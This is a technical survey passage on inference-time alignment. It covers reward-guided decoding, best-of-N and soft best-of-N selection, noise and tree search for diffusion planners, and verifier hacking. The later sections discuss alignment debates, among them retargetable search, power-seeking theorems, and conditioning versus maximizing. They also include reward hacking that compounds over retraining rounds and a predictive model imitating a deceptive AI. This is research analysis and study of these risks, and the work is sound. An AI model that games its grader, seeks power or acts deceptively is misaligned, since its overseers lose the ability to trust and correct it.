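Later results for token-by-token steering are mixed. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that Controlled Decoding did not meaningfully improve Llama3-8B-Instruct in two evaluation settings. Even weak steering noticeably lowered the average reward with one reward model, and the best setting with another raised it by only 0.06, which could be noise. The paper attributes this to the decoding method itself, though the model's earlier preference training may also have left less to gain.

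Models without such training seem to have more room to improve. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) tested reward-guided decoding on five base models, which had learned only to predict text. Ordinary decoding was the fastest but often gave unusable answers. Reward guidance brought out reasoning and coding ability that the models already had. Power sampling, which favours text that is probable under the model and uses no reward, was much slower than ordinary decoding and often made the answers worse.

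In tests of diffusion language models reported in *FastGuide* (2026), standard guidance improved reward by 0.6 to 1.0 points over best-of-N but took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long. FastGuide, which saves time by reusing earlier computations, improved reward by 0.1 to 0.65 points over best-of-N and took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long. Most existing methods for revealing several tokens at once lost much of the benefit of guidance.

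## Sampling and selecting instead of following gradients

Selecting among samples is a strong alternative to guidance for diffusion planners, as it is for language models. The simplest method scores finished plans and picks the best. Others search over the initial noise or drop weak candidates partway through denoising.

### Selecting among finished plans

To choose each action, Diffusion Veteran:

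1. fills 50 arrays with random noise and writes the robot's current state into the first column of each,
2. denoises every array in 20 steps, without guidance,
3. uses a critic to predict the return of each finished plan,
4. passes the first two states of the best plan to an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action.

The scoring function only has to give each finished plan a number and doesn't need a gradient, so it can be a simulator, a collision check or a person. A learned critic also needs less training if it doesn't have to rate partly noised plans. Lu and colleagues trained theirs for 200,000 steps, compared with a million for a critic that had to rate such plans.

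Sampling more candidates brings diminishing returns. On average, the best of 50 plans ranks at the 98th percentile of the base distribution, and the best of 100 ranks at the 99th.

Lu and colleagues compared selection with guidance by swapping the methods inside the same planner. The table shows average performance. Adroit is a simulated hand that opens doors, hammers nails, turns a pen and moves a ball. For the other tasks, each score comes from the stride (the number of time steps between planned states) that gave that method its best average.

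| Tasks | Selection | Classifier-free guidance | Classifier guidance | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 83.8 | 88.6 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| AntMaze | 83.2 | 57.1 | 71.3 | 68.3 |
| Maze2D | 163.6 | 93.5 | 127.3 | 58.8 |
| Adroit | 69.5 | 67.7 | 62.0 | 60.9 |

Selection performed best everywhere except in Kitchen, even though the guided planners had the advantage of a guidance scale tuned for each task and, for classifier-free guidance, a tuned target return. Despite this tuning, classifier guidance did slightly worse than plain sampling in Kitchen, and classifier-free guidance did worse in AntMaze.

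The comparison also favours selection because the researchers first searched for the best overall design, which turned out to use selection, and then replaced one part at a time. Selection scored lower than plain sampling in some other designs. When the AntMaze planner planned every time step instead of every 25th, selection averaged 57.8, plain sampling 59.6 and classifier guidance 66.6. When it planned every fifth step, selection averaged only 29.6, compared with 41.4 for plain sampling, so the critic's choices made the robot perform worse.

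Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the data contain many near-optimal trajectories. Maze2D and AntMaze have many, while most of the Kitchen data is mediocre. The Adroit results weakly support this explanation. On the four datasets from expert policies, selection averaged 115.4 and classifier-free guidance 111.7. On the four that mix human demonstrations with an imitation of them, selection averaged 23.6 and classifier-free guidance 23.8. The explanation also makes sense mathematically, because 50 draws will usually miss any kind of plan that makes up much less than 2% of the base distribution.

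### Soft best-of-N

In ordinary best-of-N, only N controls how far behaviour moves from the base distribution, and the result is generally not the exponential tilt. Soft best-of-N adds a second control, λ, by choosing randomly among the N plans with probability proportional to exp(λR). At λ = 0 it returns an ordinary sample, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for a fixed λ, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as N grows:

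KL(tilt ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + v/N)

Here v is the variance of exp(λR) under the base distribution, divided by the square of its mean. For large N the bound is about v/N. The paper also proves that no faster rate is possible in general.

In the earlier example of four plans with returns from 0 to 3, v is 4.4 at λ = 1.5. The bound is 0.36 nats for 10 samples, 0.04 for 100 and 0.004 for 1,000. Stronger tilts need many more samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, v can be as large as sinh²(λ/2), which is close to e^λ/4 for large λ. In that worst case, about 370 samples guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 nats at λ = 5, and about 55,000 are needed at λ = 10.

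Selecting whole plans also gets harder as the plans get longer. The paper studies sequences of m independent parts whose rewards, each between 0 and 1, are averaged. Nearly all long sequences have rewards close to the mean, so the number of samples needed to exceed the mean by ε grows exponentially with mε².

Suppose that each of 100 independent steps succeeds half the time, and the user wants at least 75 successes. A single sample achieves this with a probability of at most e^(−12.5), so best-of-N needs more than 268,000 samples on average. Drawing two candidates at every step and keeping a successful one when there is one would average 75 successes with only 200 short draws. But the steps of a real plan depend on each other, and a choice that looks good at one step can be bad later. Selecting at every step also requires a scoring function that can rate individual steps, and that function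 has to run far more often for each plan.

### Searching over the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting array determines the output, so choosing an output amounts to choosing a starting array. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a search problem for image generators, because adding denoising steps stops improving images after a few dozen.

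Random search, the first of the three methods, is best-of-N selection with a deterministic sampler. It draws many starting noise arrays, denoises them all and keeps the one whose image is rated highest.

Zero-order search refines a single starting array:

1. draw a random starting array,
2. generate several others at a fixed distance from it,
3. denoise them and rate the results,
4. make the best one the new centre and repeat from step 2.

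This method estimates by trial and error which direction raises the score, so it still needs no gradient from the scoring function. In a planner, nearby arrays usually give similar plans, so the method is better suited to improving a right-hand drive than to discovering the gap by the wall.

Search over paths selects among candidates during denoising. The program partly denoises a few arrays, makes several copies of each with slightly different added noise, and denoises the copies until they are a little cleaner than the originals. It then rates the clean image predicted from each copy, keeps the best copies and repeats. The scoring function must therefore give sensible ratings to predictions made before denoising is finished.

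All three methods run the generator many times, but this can take less computation than using a larger generator. With search, PixArt-Σ, a small image model, received an average rating of 85.6 out of 100 from a language model. FLUX.1-dev, a much larger model, received 84.3 without search and used about eleven times as much computation, by the researchers' rough estimate. Search helped less when the small model was much worse than the large one without it.

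Gradients could replace trial and error in zero-order search, but computing them requires differentiating through the entire denoising run, which takes a lot of time and memory. Ma and colleagues found no significant advantage to using gradients in their ImageNet experiments.

*Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* moves the search into training. Its method, Prior Guidance, keeps the diffusion model fixed and learns a distribution of starting noise that leads to plans with high predicted returns. The planner then needs only one sample at run time. A penalty keeps the learned noise distribution close to the original normal distribution. With a deterministic sampler, this also keeps the plans close to the base distribution, because the KL divergence between the two plan distributions can't exceed that between the two noise distributions. Prior Guidance learns the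 noise distribution for one reward, so a new reward requires more training.

### How the scoring function biases the search

Ma and colleagues found that random search can exploit a scoring function's flaws, which they call verifier hacking. On ImageNet, they selected the images that a classifier recognized most confidently. The classifier scored each image separately, ignoring variety, so the selected images became more alike as the search grew. Zero-order search and search over paths reduced this problem because they stay close to their random starting points.

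Another test used four scoring functions to select images from FLUX.1-dev for 200 varied prompts. One predicts how people would rate an image's beauty and ignores the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. ImageReward predicts people's overall preferences, and the fourth averages an image's ranks under the other three. Each search had enough computation to generate 96 images per prompt. A language model that was not used in the search graded the results on five qualities.

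| Scoring function used in the search | Beauty | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grade out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Beauty | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Searching for either beauty or a good match to the prompt made images slightly worse on the other measure, but the independent grade rose in every case. Random search with the average rank gave the highest grade, compared with 87.3 for zero-order search and 86.8 for search over paths. Random search can therefore give the best results with a good scoring function, even though it is also the fastest method at hacking one.

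The best scoring function depends on the task. On a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects have the right colours, shapes and textures, searching for images with high beauty ratings lowered texture accuracy from 0.63 to 0.58, while searching with ImageReward raised it to 0.74. Searching by average rank across three scores raised it only to 0.72, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the beauty rating being one of the three.

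### Resampling during denoising

Best-of-N uses as much computation on poor candidates as on good ones. Particle methods avoid this by moving computation to promising candidates while they are still noisy. Feynman-Kac steering, the correctors of Skreta and colleagues, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo for text all work this way.

In Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, the method appears as a form of breadth-first search, which expands all branches of a tree one level at a time. At chosen noise levels, the program predicts the clean output for each particle and rates that prediction. If f is the rating and K the number of particles, particle k gets about

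K · f(k)^τ / Σⱼ f(j)^τ

copies, where a larger τ favours high ratings more strongly. The copies then need fresh noise to become different from each other. With a deterministic sampler they would stay identical, so Zhang and colleagues keep at most one of each and let the number of particles shrink.

The ratings have to be informative while the plans are still noisy, which is hard to achieve. Suppose a half-noised plan could still become a route around either side of the table. The predicted clean plan averages the two routes and may run through the table, so a collision check could reject a particle whose possible endings are all safe.

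Repeated resampling can also select too strongly. If one particle keeps twice the rating of another through five rounds with τ = 1, it ends up with about 32 times as many descendants. Weighting particles by the change in their rating, as in twisted sequential Monte Carlo, prevents this. Otherwise, the exponents τ must add up to the intended selection strength.

Zhang and colleagues tested resampling and pruning on an image generator trained without labels, using classifiers to rate the images. Both methods produced more images of the requested class than best-of-N with the same amount of computation. Pruning worked better at small compute budgets and resampling at large ones.

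### Tree search over plans

Depth-first search follows one candidate until it fails. Zhang and colleagues denoise a single output and rate its predicted clean version along the way. If the rating falls below a threshold, the program adds noise back and tries again, up to a maximum number of retries. Harder requests therefore get more computation. On prompts that specify colours or relations between objects, the method matched best-of-N with as little as half the computation. It needs a suitable threshold for each noise level, and a threshold that is too strict wastes computation on restarts.

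Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion builds a search tree from partly denoised plans. According to *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, it usually needs a value estimator trained for the task, so it doesn't adapt easily to a reward that the user supplies only at run time. The paper's own planner, TDP, uses a tree with two levels:

1. It generates a varied set of "parent" plans. A repulsive force between plans pushes apart the features that don't affect the reward, such as joint angles when the reward depends on where a block ends up.
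2. It picks a random time step in each parent, keeps everything before that step and partly noises the rest.
3. It denoises the rest again in fewer steps, with reward gradients, to produce "child" plans.
4. It keeps the plan that the scoring function rates highest.

TDP refines plans with gradients and then selects the final one by score, and the two steps can use different scoring functions. In one task, a robot must pass a piece of gold on its way through a maze. TDP selects plans using the exact objective, which is the robot's smallest distance to the gold. For gradients, it uses the distance to the gold summed over the whole plan, which gives every step a direction.

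The table compares TDP with gradient-guided Diffuser, with drawing many plans and keeping the best, and with a version of TDP without child plans. In the second task, placing blocks in a wide area of the tabletop earns a moderate reward, and placing them in a narrow area earns a higher one.

| Task | Diffuser | Many plans, keep the best | TDP without children | TDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding gold in a maze | 6.8 | 21.1 | 24.7 | 43.7 |
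| Choosing where to place blocks | 31.1 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 66.8 |
| Placing blocks at given positions | 21.3 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 36.9 |
| Visiting several goals in AntMaze | 1.5 | 61.3 | 65.8 | 66.1 |

Diffuser used only one sample per plan in the block and AntMaze tasks, while the other methods used between 6 and 256, so its low results there partly reflect a smaller sampling budget. It is fairer to compare TDP with a method that keeps the best of many plans. Child plans made a large difference when a robot had to find gold or choose the better of two areas, but almost none in AntMaze. The repulsive force contributed less, since TDP still reached 40.1 in the gold task and 66.6 in the two-area task without it.

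### A target with a base probability of 1 in 10,000

Rare targets are the main weakness of best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* points out that N must exceed one over the target's base probability before the target is likely to appear among the samples.

Suppose only one plan in 10,000 from the generator meets the user's objective, and each plan takes 20 denoising steps, as in Diffusion Veteran. The table below gives the chance that at least one plan succeeds. The last two rows depend on assumptions about how well the scoring function works on unfinished plans.

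| Method | Plans | Denoising steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Best of 10,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 63% |
| Best of 30,000 | 30,000 | 600,000 | 95% |
| Resampling in four stages | 100 | 2,000 | over 99% |
| Guidance, then best of 50 | 50 | 1,000, plus gradients | 92% |

The resampling row assumes that success takes four stages, that a tenth of the particles pass each one, and that the scoring function can identify which ones passed. At each stage, about ten of the 100 particles survive, and the program makes ten copies of each. The last row assumes that guidance raises the chance of success from 0.01% to 5% per plan. If the scoring function gives 1 for a finished success and 0 for everything else, it provides neither intermediate ratings nor a gradient. The user then has to use best-of-N unless a network can learn to predict success.

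Sampling and guidance differ less in running time than in total computation, because a computer can denoise many plans in parallel, while guidance adds work to each denoising step. Sampling 50 candidates is therefore practical for a robot that must act quickly, but sampling 30,000 is not.

Large searches also need very accurate scoring functions. If one plan in 10,000 succeeds and the scoring function wrongly accepts one in 1,000, false successes will outnumber real ones ten to one. Only about 9% of accepted plans will then be genuine, however many the program draws.

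### Realism and adversarial outputs

Every plan that best-of-N returns is an ordinary sample from the generator, so selection can't introduce the distortions that strong guidance causes. Ma and colleagues make this point about their searches, which affect which images are chosen but not how the model denoises them. Selection can still favour impossible plans that the scoring function overrates, so SAGE adds a feasibility test. Selected outputs can also lose variety, as happened on ImageNet.

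Gradients are much better than random draws at finding inputs that fool a scoring function. An adversarial image may differ from a normal one by a precise pattern of tiny changes that random sampling would almost never produce. Best-of-N can multiply such an image's probability by at most N, while gradient guidance has no comparable limit. Zero-order search protects against this less than best-of-N does, because after many small moves the starting array may no longer resemble a random draw.

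Zhang and colleagues reduced the danger by using one classifier for the gradients and another for selection. An image that exploits a flaw in the first may not fool the second. A third classifier judged the results for two ImageNet classes:

| Images per selection | One classifier for both | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% |

The figures are the shares of images that showed the requested class. Using separate classifiers gave a higher share with four images than using a single one did with eight. Separate classifiers would help less if both made the same errors.

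### Combining gradients and selection

Combining selection with gradient guidance works best when good plans are rare and the possible plans fall into distinct groups. Selection chooses between the groups, which gradients often can't do, and gradients improve the candidates so that selection needs fewer samples.

Zhang and colleagues use gradients for what they call local search. At each noise level, the program repeatedly denoises the sample a little, moves it up the gradient and adds noise back so that the diffusion model can correct adversarial changes. The researchers prove that with infinitely many denoising steps, this procedure is the same as taking Langevin steps on a series of distributions that ends at the tilted one.

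They tested the combination on two very large mazes, with a scoring function that penalized each planned position inside a wall by its squared distance from the nearest edge. On the hardest route, between opposite corners, plain sampling rarely found a valid plan, and the planner needed several rounds of local search. Adding breadth-first or depth-first search raised the success rate above 90% in both mazes, with less computation than best-of-N. The scoring function used the true layout of the maze, which a robot in an unfamiliar building would not have.

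The same approach worked with a learned critic and a diffusion policy on the nine D4RL datasets from walking and running robots. It averaged 86.1, close to 86.3 for Diffusion-QL and 86.6 for QGPO, which trains an extra network to guide noisy actions. The search used QGPO's policy and critic without the extra network, so it needed one less training stage but scored half a point lower than QGPO. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that searching at run time takes more tuning than the trained methods do.

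## How conditioning differs from an explicit scoring function

A search uses an explicit scoring function that the user can replace, while Decision Transformer encodes information about reward throughout its weights. Guided planners and planners with a critic fall in between. The degree to which the objective is separate from the rest of the planner determines which new goals the planner can accept. It also matters in a long-running argument about whether conditioning is safer than maximizing.

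### Search that accepts any goal

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) uses "general-purpose search" to mean any process that takes a goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that does well on it. The definition leaves open how the process finds the plan. We can test whether the process works by evaluating the consequences of its plans, but the process need not find plans that way.

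Wentworth thinks that efficient search rarely works by "babble and prune", the common picture in which a planner generates whole plans and discards the bad ones. Someone planning a grocery trip has little free time and many shops to choose from, so they first find a free hour and then pick a shop near where they will be, without comparing complete itineraries. A program finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle likewise solves smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento. It can call itself on these because it accepts any pair of endpoints.

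Fast searches also need heuristics, or rules of thumb. Wentworth argues that a program can generate heuristics that depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal, by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination in the maze.

Leon Lang, a commenter on the post, objects that something still has to try candidates. For example, a program that lists the open shops must go through a database of all shops. Wentworth replies that trial and error works for small subproblems but scales very badly to large ones. Best-of-N also scales badly to long plans.

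### Retargeting a trained network

Wentworth is mainly interested in networks that learn to search without anyone designing them to. He argues that training favours compact solutions, and that one general search procedure takes up less of a network than many specialized ones. Ivan Vendrov disputes the compactness argument in the comments. If it were true, he would expect that researchers could shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance drops sharply beyond a factor of about two. But he accepts that general ways of generating heuristics make a learned search more likely.

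Wentworth's proposal, "retarget the search", depends on networks learning to search. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which reveal what a network computes internally, to find the search process and the network's own representation of what people want. They would then make that representation the goal of the search. This would remove the risk that training had produced a different goal from the intended one. Someone would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent system.

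Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that the systems that matter will contain such a search. He considers the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with weak arguments behind it. He also points out that a network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then the result depends mostly on whatever proposes the plans, and giving the search a new goal would leave that part unchanged.

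In the discussion that followed, Shah asked why a network that runs one search for one fixed goal wouldn't just learn shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth instead has in mind a network that calls the same search procedure on many subproblems, where researchers replace only the goal of the outermost call. Shah granted that a network could be built this way but still expected real ones to be heavily tuned to their training tasks. He held to this after OpenAI's o-series models showed how much language models gain from longer reasoning. A user can redirect such a model by changing its prompt or the evaluator that picks among its answers, but that doesn't show that the network contains an explicit goal.

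### A chess engine and a matrix inversion

The chess engine Stockfish is a difficult case for any definition that ties search to retargetability. It examines possible moves and their consequences, so it clearly searches. But its estimates of who is winning and its tables of solved endgames are useful only for winning at chess. To make it keep as many pawns as possible, a programmer would have to replace nearly all of them. One reply is that retargetability is a matter of degree. The programmer could keep the basic planning algorithm, so the changes would still be shorter to describe than a new program.

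Oliver Sourbut, another commenter on Wentworth's post, thinks the definition also lets in too much. Matrix inversion, a standard way to fit a line to data, solves a wide range of problems. It finds the line with the smallest squared error for any dataset, but does so without comparing candidate lines. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for procedures that generate and evaluate options. On his view, a person who considers whether matrix inversion suits a problem is deliberating, but the inversion itself is a very good heuristic.

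Whether a system accepts new goals is a separate question from whether it compares alternatives. Stockfish compares alternatives but hardly accepts new goals. Matrix inversion accepts new goals without comparing alternatives, and Decision Transformer is closer to this, since it turns a requested return directly into an action.

### Retargetability as a counting argument

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal definition that looks only at choices and ignores how the system makes them. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that a decision-maker picks an outcome in the set X when its settings are θ, for example a list of utilities. The decision-maker is retargetable from set A to set B if there is one rearrangement φ of the settings that reverses every preference for A:

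if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

Turner and Tadepalli use a simplified version of Pac-Man with three outcomes. Pac-Man can die immediately, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximizer chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10 and fruit in the other four. Whenever it prefers death, swapping death's utility with that of either fruit reverses the choice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for two options A and B, if n suitable rearrangements exist, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

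Pac-Man can reach the larger set of outcomes only by staying alive, and the paper calls keeping more options open in this way seeking power. The same counting argument applies to systems that weight outcomes exponentially, keep the best of k random draws, accept anything above a threshold, quantilize, or even minimize utility. Milder selection rules therefore don't remove the tendency to seek power by themselves.

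For best-of-k and quantilizers, however, the proofs assume that the base distribution makes all available outcomes equally likely, and a learned generator's distribution does not. Suppose that 90% of recorded games end in immediate death, 5% with the cherry and 5% with the apple. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then chooses death at least 80% of the time under all six assignments, so it is not retargetable towards fruit. Stronger selection can restore the tendency. With q = 0.05, the quantilizer chooses fruit under four of the six assignments, as the maximizer does.

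The definition also requires much less than following instructions. A system counts as retargetable towards the larger set even if it ignores its settings and picks outcomes at random, or does the opposite of what the user wants. Because people choose goals for reasons, the theorem's count of goal rearrangements is not a probability that a real system will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build such a system.

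They do expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and illustrate this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards could send it elsewhere. A better explorer that knows the next three rooms might stay for a key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to get a sword if the programmer swaps the two values. Data coverage sets a similar limit on planners that learn from fixed recordings.

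In the game, the retargetable object is the whole training process, which turns rewards into a policy. The same is true of Decision Transformer, so the theorem, if it applies at all, applies to relabelling and retraining, not to the finished network.

### Four designs compared

The table applies both questions to the main kinds of planner, along with what happens when the goal lies outside the data.

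| | Maximizing search | Return-conditioned model | Gradient-guided generator | Generator with selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals the user can state | Any function of the predicted plan | Levels of the reward used as a label | Anything with a useful gradient | Anything that can rate a finished plan |
| What a new kind of goal requires | A new scoring function | Relabelling and retraining | A new formula or return predictor | A new scoring function or critic |
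| Compares alternatives | Yes | No | No, it follows the slope from one plan | Yes, among N plans |
| Goal outside the data | Pursues it, and may exploit model errors | Training doesn't determine the output | May leave the data and become infeasible | Returns the best ordinary plan it drew |

Suppose every recorded drive across the room ends at the door, with stopping points normally distributed along the wall with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The user wants the robot to go to a window 2 metres further along. A search with an accurate dynamics model can find a route to the window, but a return-conditioned model has no input for specifying the new destination.

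A selector that draws 100 plans gets the robot about half a metre closer to the window on average. The window is ten standard deviations from the door, so drawing a plan that reaches it would take around 10²³ attempts. Guidance can move the robot further. If the reward is the negative squared distance from the window and λ = 112.5, the exact tilt stops the robot 1.8 metres along the wall on average. But no recorded drive ended near that point, so a real diffusion model would have to extrapolate to plan a route to it.

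Shah's remark about plan proposals describes the selector exactly. Its goal is completely separate and easy to replace, but the selector can choose only among the plans the generator produces. A practical search has a related problem if it saves time by relying on a learned value function, as Stockfish relies on its estimates, because that function also has to change with the goal.

The table describes only the algorithm outside the network. A model trained to imitate people who plan might learn to plan a few steps ahead itself, because that may be the best way to predict them. It would then compare alternatives internally, even though its designers trained it only to predict.

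### The case for conditioning

Charlie Steiner argued in 2022 that conditioning was better than reinforcement learning from human feedback for the language models of the time. In his version of conditioning, each training text begins with a rating from people, and the user asks for a high one. The argument has four steps:

1. Human raters have biases, and some texts get high ratings by exploiting them.
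2. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest ratings it can get, whatever earns them.
3. A conditioned model imitates the texts that received the requested rating.
4. People regularly earn good ratings honestly, so a request for a good but ordinary rating produces mostly honest texts.

Suppose 10% of texts are rated 8 out of 10, and 1% of these exploit the raters. Another 0.1% are rated 10, and half of these exploit the raters. A perfectly trained model would then exploit the raters 1% of the time when asked for an 8 and half the time when asked for a 10. Steiner acknowledges that the problem grows as the requested rating becomes more extreme. He also notes that conditioned models tend to perform worse, because learning the whole distribution of texts is harder than learning to write highly rated ones. He thought the comparison was less clear for agents that act in the real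 world.

Step 2 is the weak point, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty optimizes toward the exponential tilt, and a conditioned model can reach the same tilt with suitably chosen targets. Either method can therefore stay as close to the data, or move as far from it, as the other. Steiner's argument supports requesting levels that appear often in the data. Conditioning makes this easy, but it also lets a user request less common levels, such as 10.

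Alex Turner, who co-wrote the retargetability paper, has a separate argument against maximizing. He imagines an AI in which an actor proposes plans and a grader predicts how many diamonds each will produce. He supposes that training works perfectly and the actor wants only to find the plan with the highest grade. Diamonds then matter to the actor only as far as the grader is right. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A learned grader will badly overrate some of them, and a capable actor looks for exactly those plans.

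Turner thinks the design itself creates this problem, because the system uses computation to search for inputs that its own grader must then withstand. He does not object to planning. Someone who wants to have fun will judge plans by how much fun they expect, but will reject a plan that works only by tricking them into expecting fun. That plan would be acceptable to someone who wants the favourable prediction itself. Turner would rather build systems whose values influence which plans they generate.

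If he is right, a return-conditioned model is the generative design least exposed to grader errors. It uses no grader at run time, so a false rating matters only if it is in the training data. Selection and gradient guidance both use a grader at run time, and the measured cases of over-optimization support the premise that learned graders have errors that optimization can exploit.

One objection to Turner is that a system that learns values directly may learn the wrong ones. Showing that graders can be fooled doesn't show that learning the wrong values is any less likely or harmful. Another objection is that a system that doesn't maximize could lose to a competitor that does. Turner answers that maximizing over every possible plan wastes effort, so it need not be the stronger strategy. I find the first objection more serious because nobody has measured how the two risks compare.

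### Retraining on conditioned output

A conditioned model rarely does much better than the best examples in its data. Sam Marks has examined a way around this limit, the online decision transformer, which acts in its environment, adds its own trajectories to the training data, retrains and repeats. Marks hoped this would keep some of the safety of imitation, because a new behaviour would start out rare and take many rounds to become common, so people would have time to notice it and give negative feedback. He also warned that after enough rounds, a model could treat reward hacking or deception as both normal and highly rewarded.

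The warning follows from the mathematics of the tilt. If each round applies a tilt of strength λ and the model learns the result perfectly, then after n rounds

pₙ(τ) ∝ p(τ) exp(nλR(τ))

Tilting for n rounds is equivalent to a single tilt n times as strong, so the process approaches maximization over time even though no single round maximizes. In the earlier example of four plans with returns from 0 to 3, the best plan has a base probability of 5%. With a weak tilt of λ = 0.5, its probability rises to 14% after one round, 48% after three and 91% after seven.

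Marks prefers a version that conditions on a high percentile of the returns seen so far. This is like the top-5% scheme from the debate over Jermyn's post, in which a rare plan can become twenty times as likely each round. If one plan in a million is an exploit with the highest possible rating, its share of the output is 0.04% in the second round, 0.8% in the third, 16% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth.

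One safeguard he suggests is to keep a fixed share of human examples in the training data. In this example, a share of half reduces the exploit's growth from twentyfold to about tenfold per round, so it takes over in the sixth round instead of the fifth. Stopping the growth would require a human share above 95%.

Human review looks more promising here. A check of 200 outputs in the third round would have an 80% chance of including at least one exploit. But the reviewers must recognize it, and they may make the same mistake as the rating system. Marks proposed experiments in small simulated worlds to see whether bad behaviour appears gradually enough for people to catch it.

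### How an extraordinary result would come about

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) raises a different worry, which develops the concern in Jermyn's post on quantilizers that a model asked for exceptional biology might imitate a deceptive AI. A predictive model has to infer what kind of process would have produced work that meets the condition it is given. That process is most likely a skilled person when the condition is good human work, but it may be an AI system when the work is beyond any person's ability, and there is no guarantee that this system would be well-intentioned.

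The effect can be large even when AI authors are rare. Suppose the model expects 0.1% of texts to come from advanced AI systems, and that people write a good essay 10% of the time and these systems 50% of the time. A request for a good essay then leads the model to imitate an AI in only 0.5% of cases. If the user instead asks for a mathematical proof that people produce once in a million attempts and AI systems once in a hundred, the chance that the model imitates an AI rises to 91%.

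Something similar can happen to the robot in the room. Its fastest real crossing takes four seconds, so a recording that shows three is most likely wrong. If the clock stopped for part of a five-second drive and recorded only three seconds, a request for −3 leads the model to imitate that five-second drive.

The worry applies only if the model has a concept of dangerous AI authors and can imitate them well enough to cause harm. Users can make such authors less likely by describing a setting in which advanced AI doesn't exist. If that lowers the prior probability of an AI author from 0.1% to 0.001%, the chance that the model imitates an AI when writing the proof falls from 91% to 9%. Users can also split a hard problem into steps that a skilled person could plausibly complete. The argument doesn't make maximizing a score look safer, because human examples wouldn't constrain a search for the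 same proof. But it does mean that conditioning gives the least protection for the requests where people would most want a superhuman planner.
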